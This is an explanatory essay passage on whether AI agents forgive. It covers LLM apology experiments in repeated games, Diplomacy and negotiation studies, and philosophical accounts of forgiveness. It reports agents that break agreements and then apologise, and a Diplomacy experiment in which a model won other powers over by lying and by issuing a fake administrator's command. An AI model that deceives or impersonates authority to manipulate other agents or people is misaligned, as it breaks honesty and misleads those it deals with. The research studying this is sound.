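Gemini's trials provide the best sign in the experiment that adding a payment to an apology can change the response. Its offenders apologised in all 30 trials and always cooperated afterwards. The exploited agent cooperated in all eight trials with a payment but in only four of the 22 without one. A shared history cannot explain this difference, since the prompt included none. However, the researchers used three versions of the payoffs, which may have affected both the payments and the responses. Offenders that paid may also have written more convincing messages. One explained that it was splitting the penalty equally to prove that it wanted to cooperate.

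With Claude, by contrast, both agents cooperated less often when there was a payment (three of 14 trials) than when there was none (nine of 16). Mistral always paid, and its exploited agents forgave in one of 30 trials.

Every language model's average payment exceeded the 2 points that an offender saved by defecting in two of the three payoff versions. In Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' evolutionary model, this condition kept apologies honest. However, the experiment ended after the next move and the payments never counted toward a final score, so an agent could offer one without giving up anything.

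An agent can also make amends through its moves. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had two Gemini Pro agents repeatedly choose quantities in a simulated market. If each agent considered only its own profit, both would choose 5 and earn 25 a round. Through gradual concessions, they reached 3.75 each by round 5 and earned 28.1.

In round 6 the researchers forced one agent to raise its quantity to 5.625, the most profitable choice against a partner producing 3.75. The other agent retaliated by raising its own quantity to 5. The researchers then cut the offender's quantity to 2.5 in round 7, and the other agent went straight back to 3.75. Yao and colleagues call the cut an apology, but the agents exchanged no words, and the cut worked more like compensation. Even with the partner back at 3.75, producing 2.5 costs the offender 6.25 in profit compared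 with normal cooperation, while the original deviation gains only about 3.5 against an unsuspecting partner.

This test shows that the agent's retaliation could end, but it doesn't show that the extra concession was necessary, because the researchers did not report a version in which the offender only went back to 3.75. The agent may also have been following instructions. Yao and colleagues give an example of a cooperative prompt, written for a related game, that told agents to match a partner's low bids and punish exploitation in the next round.

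### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe. Players negotiate before each round of simultaneous moves, and nothing obliges them to keep their agreements. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied the game in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. They used an earlier kind of agent, which learned to play through reinforcement learning and negotiated by proposing formal contracts instead of writing messages.

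Agents that could negotiate binding contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not negotiate. When contracts were not binding, even simple agents that broke them won almost three times as often as agents that never did. The researchers then programmed agents to retaliate against anyone who broke a contract. Once most agents did this, the simple contract-breakers won less often than agents that always kept their word.

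A more sophisticated contract-breaker, which optimised its behaviour against the retaliators, broke agreements very rarely and kept a slight advantage. Retaliating also harmed the retaliators themselves, so a population of them was not completely stable if its members went on learning. These results support the theoretical case against excessive generosity. They are less informative about forgiveness, because Kramár and colleagues built the retaliation in and measured how often agents won, not whether victims dealt again with an agent that had started keeping its word.

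In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play the board game Diplomacy in ordinary language. In one experiment, they set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations using one assigned method. Mistral Small played all the other powers. Over 20 trials per method, a "sincere apology" made powers drop the label "enemy" much more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy did.

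Lying was also much more effective than those three appeals. A fake administrator's command succeeded about as often as the best honest or dishonest persuasion, and it shifted relations more than twice as far. Mistral Small may therefore have been easy to influence in general rather than particularly ready to forgive. Duffy and colleagues recorded only how the other powers described Turkey after one round of negotiation, so it is unclear whether those powers would have stopped attacking it.

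### What negotiation studies measure

Most studies of bargaining between language models record prices, agreement rates or tone, and very few measure how an agent treats a partner who has broken a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a typical study of supply-chain bargaining, evaluates agents by how often they agree, how many rounds they take and how much of the possible gain they achieve. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) classifies the tactics in players' messages and relates them to success in the game. In either study, a model that forgave a broken promise could get the same results as one that never encountered one.

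Hostile tone has received more attention. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), models played buyers and sellers with assigned emotions and bargained over the price of a product. Sellers cut their prices relatively steeply for angry buyers, but 87% of these negotiations ended in rejection and only 0.4% in acceptance. Happy buyers got smaller price cuts but more deals. The concessions suggest that sellers were not simply punishing rudeness. The angry buyers may have turned down improved offers because of their instructions.

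*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) comes closest to measuring a response to a hostile move. Its agents negotiated with words and numerical bids. The table shows how agents responded when the other side dismissed their position, grouped by how the negotiation ended.

| Response to a dismissal | Negotiation ended in agreement | Negotiation broke down |
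|---|---|---|
| Pushed back in words | 54% | 52% |
| Dismissed the other side in turn | 26% | 33% |
| Raised the bid | 54% | 71% |
| Lowered the bid | 40% | 23% |

The words were confrontational in both cases, but the bids differed much more. An agent could answer sharply while making a concession that helped secure a deal, the reverse of a friendly apology followed by another defection. Rating only tone would have missed most of the difference between success and failure. However, sorting responses by outcome doesn't show that concessions produced the agreements, because some disputes may have been easier to settle from the start.

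*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) provides a usable definition of a broken deal. An agent abandons an agreement if it publicly makes a specific commitment and then acts against it without warning or renegotiating. The definition also covers one-sided statements if they were specific enough for the partner to rely on. Applied to repeated negotiations, it would identify when a partner has something to forgive.

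*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studies agents that negotiate repeatedly in groups that may include one covert adversary. The agents score one another's trustworthiness after each game. The paper defines the "trust–agreement gap" as the value that agents lose by failing to act on these scores. If such a gap is common, an agent could trust a partner less after a broken deal but still offer the same terms, or regain trust in the partner but still refuse to deal.

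Researchers could measure forgiveness in bargaining much as economists measure it in pricing algorithms. They would make one agent break a single agreement and keep all later ones, then count the rounds until its partner offers the old terms again. Repeating the test and randomly assigning whether the agent apologizes would show whether the apology makes any difference.

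## Whether strategic forgiveness is moral forgiveness

A randomly inserted apology might lead an agent to restore its old terms after a broken deal, but the agent would not necessarily have forgiven anyone in the moral sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness*, a 2026 entry by Luke Russell and Brandon Warmke, describes forgiveness as a relation between a victim, a wrongdoer and a particular wrong, in which the victim moves on while still judging that the wrongdoer was to blame.

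A defection need not be a wrong. When pricing algorithms return to high prices after a rival's price cut, they show forgiveness in the behavioural sense. But the cut helped customers and wronged nobody, so there was nothing to forgive. Some philosophers allow that a person can mistakenly forgive an innocent act, but only if the person believes the act was wrong. An algorithm that sets prices from a table of estimated profits has no such belief, so it does not forgive even in this mistaken sense.

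### What philosophers require

Philosophers disagree about what a victim gives up by forgiving. They usually start from two 1726 sermons by Joseph Butler, an English bishop. Many later writers, including Jeffrie Murphy, read Butler as saying that forgiving means giving up resentment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness in the History of Western Philosophy* calls this a misreading. Butler thought resentment was natural and useful because it moves people to protect themselves and deter wrongdoing. In his view, forgiving means keeping resentment from growing into revenge, so a victim can forgive and still be resentful. A strategy that retaliates just enough to deter defection and then stops is a little like this, though it has no resentment to restrain.

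Murphy thought that a wrongdoer who morally injures someone also sends the message "I count but you do not". *Moral Grounds for Forgiveness* quotes his explanation that such contempt feels threatening because people's self-respect depends partly on what others think of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose payoff drops from 3 to 0 loses three points, but the payoffs do not represent the insult.

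In *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, Pamela Hieronymi (2001) argues that a forgiver has to keep three judgements: that the act was a serious wrong, that the wrongdoer is a responsible person of whom one could expect better, and that the victim ought not to be treated that way. A victim who gives up any of them is no longer forgiving. For instance, a victim who thinks "you really can't expect any better of her" has lowered the wrongdoer's standing rather than forgiven her.

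These judgements also justify resentment, so it is hard to see how a victim could keep all three and stop resenting. Hieronymi answers that a resentful victim is protesting against a claim the past act still implies, that such treatment is acceptable. A wrongdoer who apologises no longer endorses that claim, so the victim no longer has a reason to protest, although the act was as wrong as before. Taking a pill to remove the resentment would not count as forgiveness, because it would give the victim no new reason to stop protesting.

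Hieronymi also separates forgiveness from trust. A victim can accept that an apology is sincere, stop resenting the offence, and still expect the offender to do it again. Most philosophers likewise think a victim can forgive without reconciling, and many think a forgiver can go on punishing. Returning to cooperation is closer to reconciliation than to forgiveness, so an agent could forgive a partner and never cooperate with it again. Every measure based on moves would record that agent as unforgiving. These measures can also record forgiveness where there is none, since a frightened victim may resume dealings with someone they still resent.

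### Excusing, forgetting, condoning and mercy

Philosophers separate forgiveness from several other ways of getting past an offence, and most forgiving strategies resemble one of those more closely.

**Excusing** means deciding that the offender was not to blame. Most philosophers think it rules out forgiveness, because it removes the fault that there would have been to forgive. Overlooking a defection because it was probably an error belongs here. Suppose that a partner means to cooperate with probability m, and that a fraction ε of moves flip. The probability that an observed defection was a mistake is then

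$$\frac{m\varepsilon}{m\varepsilon + (1-m)(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

If one move in eight flips, the chance that a defection was accidental is 73% for a partner who means to cooperate 95% of the time, and 12.5% for a partner who means to cooperate half the time. A player who excuses accidental defections should therefore be lenient with the first partner and strict with the second. DBS, the program that won Harper and colleagues' noisy tournament, does roughly this.

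Generous tit-for-tat forgives at the same rate whether the partner is reliable or not. Its designer has a reason for choosing that rate, but there is no reason for the player to let one defection pass and punish the next. If forgiving is something people do for a reason, as Murphy and Hieronymi hold, cooperating at random after defections doesn't qualify. Some philosophers think a victim can also forgive passively, by noticing years later that the resentment has gone, but this still requires the victim to have felt resentment, which generous tit-for-tat does not feel.

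**Forgetting** is the nearest match for strategies with a short memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that merely forgetting a wrong is not enough to forgive it. Russell argues that forgivers must still remember the wrong when they forgive it, though they may forget it later. A memory-one player that cooperates straight after being exploited meets this condition, because the defection is still in its memory. A win-stay, lose-shift player that cooperates after mutual defection does not, because its memory no longer shows who defected first. Language models that cooperate more when they see fewer past rounds may also be doing so because they have lost the record of earlier defections.

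**Condoning** can mean that the victim wrongly believes the act was acceptable, or that the victim knows it was wrong but doesn't resist it strongly enough. The second meaning corresponds fairly exactly to exceeding the limit on generosity, above which a player resists so weakly that opponents gain by exploiting it. Russell thinks a person can condone a wrong by forgiving it too readily, so condoning and forgiving can overlap.

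**Mercy**, in its everyday sense, means punishing less than one could. Because it concerns how a player treats an offender, it can be observed in moves more directly than forgiveness can. The forgiveness rate arguably measures mercy, at least for players who could have retaliated. A victim can still forgive an offender who has served the full penalty, but can no longer show mercy because there is no penalty left to reduce.

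A learned strategy can also return to cooperation because cooperating brings more reward. Many philosophers hold that giving up a grievance for selfish reasons isn't forgiveness, and call it "letting go of blame" instead. Others reply that therapists routinely advise people to forgive for their own peace of mind, and that it would be odd to say that none of those people ever forgive. The second view seems closer to how people use the word, so a selfish motive doesn't by itself rule out forgiveness. But a person who forgives for selfish reasons still has a grievance to let go of, whereas a Q-learner that resumes cooperation has only compared its estimates of the reward from cooperating and from defecting.

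### Accounts that require less inner feeling

The case for a closer connection between strategic and moral forgiveness begins with biology. In *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013), McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak argue that revenge evolved because it deters people from causing harm. But revenge can also start a feud or destroy a useful relationship, so humans evolved a second system that suppresses revenge when it would do them more harm than good. This forgiveness system relies on estimates of how likely the offender is to cause harm again and how valuable the relationship will be.

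Some of the evidence comes from a study that followed people for 100 days after someone had harmed them. Victims who valued the relationship more forgave faster, even after the researchers accounted for how painful the offence was, whether it was intentional, and whether the offender had apologised. But the victims rated the relationship's value themselves, and those who had begun to forgive may have rated it more highly as a result. Billingsley and Losin (2017), from McCullough's own department at the University of Miami, write that behavioural research generally supports the model.

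Both estimates have counterparts in repeated games. A partner's record indicates the risk of further exploitation, while the payoffs and the chance of another round determine what the relationship is worth. Some language models respond to the relationship's worth, as three of the five in Pal and colleagues' experiment did when cooperating required giving up more of their own payoff. Claude Sonnet 4, which played a rule called Forgiver, hardly responded, so on this account it behaved less like a human forgiver.

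McCullough and colleagues define function as biologists do, as the effect that caused a trait to evolve. Generous tit-for-tat spread in evolutionary simulations because it restored cooperation after errors, so it has much the same function that they attribute to human forgiveness. They mention generous tit-for-tat as a strategy that reduces the risk of endless retaliation. The match is weaker for a language model, which may forgive because it learned from examples of forgiveness in its training text.

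But they don't count every failure to retaliate as forgiveness. A victim who doesn't retaliate because it would leave them worse off has merely accepted the loss. The naive learner that kept cooperating while Lee and colleagues' DUOS exploited it seems closer to acceptance, since it did nothing to change how DUOS treated it.

Another difference is what forgiveness is supposed to change in the offender. McCullough and colleagues use a "welfare tradeoff ratio" for the weight that one person gives to another's welfare. Someone with a ratio of 1:2 would take a gain of 1 even if it made the other person lose up to 2. People have one ratio for when the other person could find out and respond, and another that applies even in secret. Revenge raises the first ratio by making the offender more careful, whereas forgiveness is meant to raise the second.

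An agent that maximises only its own payoff has no equivalent of the second ratio. It cooperates with a forgiving partner because of what that partner will do next, and would exploit the partner if there were no consequences. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' benevolent agents nominally had a ratio of 1:1, but it came from their instructions, not from their partners' forgiveness.

Even a complete functional account of forgiveness would not replace the philosophical requirements. Hunger evolved because eating keeps animals alive, but a person eating a peach is seldom thinking about survival. Similarly, the capacity to forgive may exist because it preserved alliances, while a particular victim forgives because the offender is sorry. McCullough and colleagues and Hieronymi can therefore both be right, since the former explain why people have the capacity and the latter describes what people do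 when they use it. Adams (2013), replying to McCullough and colleagues, proposes that emotional reactions often influence revenge more than deliberate decisions do. If so, comparing estimated losses and gains leaves out much of what a human forgiver has to overcome.

In *Forgiveness*, Norlock (2020) contrasts philosophers who treat forgiveness as an inner change with those who treat it as a social practice that releases the offender. In one version of the second view, saying "I forgive you" works like cancelling a debt. The offender no longer has to apologise or make amends, and the victim takes on a duty to stop blaming. On this account, a victim who says this sincerely has forgiven, even if strong resentment remains. Warmke adds that a forgiver who later blames the offender or seeks revenge now wrongs the offender.

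This removes the demand for feeling, the hardest one for a program to meet. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' simulated players have a kind of debt to cancel. A player who breaks an agreement owes the other player 4, so a player who accepts an apology worth 2 and keeps the agreement has in effect waived the remaining 2. Language models can go further and declare a matter closed. An agent that did so and then retaliated for the same defection would have broken its word, and researchers could count such breaches much as they count broken promises to cooperate.

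The remaining requirement is that the players have obligations. The simulated player "owes" 4 only in the sense that the program will subtract it. Nobody could reproach the player for failing to pay, and it has no duty that a partner could lift. It is harder to say whether a language model can bind itself by a declaration, but producing the right sentence is not enough to show that it can.

Critics also doubt that the account accurately describes human forgiveness. People forgive the dead, forgive without telling anyone, and sometimes say "I forgive you" and then find that they have not. Some defenders respond that only certain acts of forgiveness work by changing obligations. That reply allows for a kind of forgiveness without feeling, but it makes less clear what follows from a report that an agent has "forgiven".

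Philosophers have already debated whether organised groups can forgive without feelings. Charles Griswold argues that a group cannot forgive because it cannot feel resentment. Others, such as Linda Radzik, think that a committee or government can weigh evidence of remorse and resolve to withhold further blame. If Radzik is right, a lack of emotion would not by itself prevent a program from forgiving. The comparison is limited, however, because a group consists of people who can be wronged and can hold one another responsible.

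### How people respond when they can see intentions

Excusing depends on what the other player meant to do, which players in noisy games usually have to guess. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, revealed this to some players. Their participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 7/8 chance of another round, and a computer reversed one move in eight. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points and gave the partner either 3 or 8. In one condition players saw both the move their partner had chosen and the move the computer carried out, and in another they saw only the move carried out. A third condition had no errors. The 338 participants included 210 whose results Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had reported earlier.

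The table covers each session's last four games. Leniency is how often a player who had cooperated until then kept cooperating after a partner's first defection. Where intentions were visible, the measure uses the first defection that the partner chose.

| | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation, benefit of 3** | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| **Cooperation, benefit of 8** | 59% | 75% | 78% |
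| **Leniency, benefit of 3** | 29% | 28% | 15% |
| **Leniency, benefit of 8** | 66% | 55% | 42% |

Letting players see their partners' intentions restored cooperation to about the level of games without errors, or slightly above it. When a partner's intended move differed from the executed one, players based their next move on the intended one 82% of the time, so they evidently excused most accidents.

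The leniency figures suggest that players were not only excusing accidents. With the larger benefit, players continued to cooperate after 55% of first defections that they knew were deliberate, so they could not have been excusing an accident in those cases. (The computer had turned about one in eight of these defections into cooperation, so a few did no harm.) These players may have been forgiving in a fuller sense, or only patient.

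Payoffs don't help decide between those explanations. Rand and colleagues estimated that, with the larger benefit and visible intentions, a player who retaliated only after three deliberate defections in a row would earn 37.4 points a game. That compares with 37.7 for a player who followed tit-for-tat based on intentions and 37.6 for one who never cooperated again after a deliberate defection. Because leniency lowered the expected score so little, it could have come from kindness, habit or indifference.

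A minority of players did not separate accidents from offences as moral philosophers would. With the smaller benefit, an estimated 15% used a strategy that counted a partner's accidental defections against the partner. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players may have disliked earning less than their partner, or feared that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first. With the larger benefit, an estimated 19% overlooked a deliberate defection if the computer turned it into cooperation.

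Attention to intentions is not in itself a sign of moral judgement. Even a purely selfish player would attend to them in a repeated game, because two players profit most from cooperating if they respond to each other's choices and ignore accidents. Single-round games are more informative because players gain nothing there by rewarding good intentions. Rand and colleagues cite an experiment by Gary Charness and David Levine in which 59% of people rewarded a partner whose good intention had a good result, but only 28% did when the result was bad. Many people therefore respond to intentions even when they gain nothing by it, but they pay more attention to results than players in the repeated game did.

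Wording can change how deliberate an act seems. In a follow-up with 96 people, Rand and colleagues described a similar chance process as either an error or a lottery. People who read about an error rated the resulting defection 2.3 on a seven-point scale of intentionality, while those who read about a lottery rated it 3.3. A language model's apparent willingness to excuse a defection could depend on the same choice of words.

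Players usually can't see each other's intentions, but they can describe their own. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), players in a noisy game could announce the move they intended. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when it brought high returns and reduced it when returns were lower, so letting players explain a defection can do harm when they are more tempted to lie.

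### Evidence that would bear on a learned system

Researchers could run a modified version of Rand and colleagues' experiment on language models. A partner who defects on purpose is more likely to do so again, so even a model that only predicts its partner's behaviour will treat deliberate and accidental defections differently. To rule out this explanation, the experimenters could tell the model that a program with a known strategy will play all the partner's remaining moves. The model would then choose how much of a small bonus to give the original partner, without affecting its own payoff. If it still gave less after a deliberate defection, it would be responding to the intention itself, as many people do in single-round games.

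In an apology, the sender usually admits that the act was wrong and hints at what they will do next. On Hieronymi's account, the admission is what answers the protest. Experimenters could therefore compare a message that only admits the wrong with one that only announces cooperation, after establishing that both predict the sender's next move equally well. If a model responded only to the announcement, it would be using apologies to predict the sender's behavior.

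Many philosophers also think that only the victim of an offence can forgive it. The philosopher P. F. Strawson drew a related distinction, holding that only victims feel resentment, while onlookers feel indignation. Researchers could test whether a learned agent treats the two positions differently by showing it two versions of the same defection, one in which it was the victim and one in which a stranger was, with identical payoffs and prospects. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents could not have distinguished the two versions, because they saw a partner's last move but not whom it had hurt.

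The agent should also recognise when no offence has occurred. Ufeoshi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes apologised after both agents had cooperated. Another difficulty is that the researchers made up every earlier outcome in their experiment, so an agent that "forgave" its partner had only read about a defection that never happened.

Passing all these tests would show that an agent distinguishes offences from accidents, treats an apology as more than a prediction, and tracks whose grievance it is. That would rule out random generosity, forgetting and simple payoff maximisation, but it would not show that the agent had ever resented anything. A language model has been trained on many accounts of people forgiving one another, so it could produce the whole pattern by continuing a familiar kind of story. Ufeoshi and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about inner sincerity,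 and treat the reasons their models gave for apologising as statements to compare with later moves.

Looking inside the model could help answer part of this question. Researchers might find an internal state that follows deliberate offences, makes retaliation more likely, and fades after an apology. Such a state would function partly as resentment does in people. Whether it would be resentment depends on whether resentment has to be felt and whether others can wrong the agent. More rounds of the prisoner's dilemma cannot settle either question, or the disagreement between Hieronymi, who holds that a victim who still resents an offence has not forgiven it, and philosophers who hold that a sincere "I forgive you" is enough.
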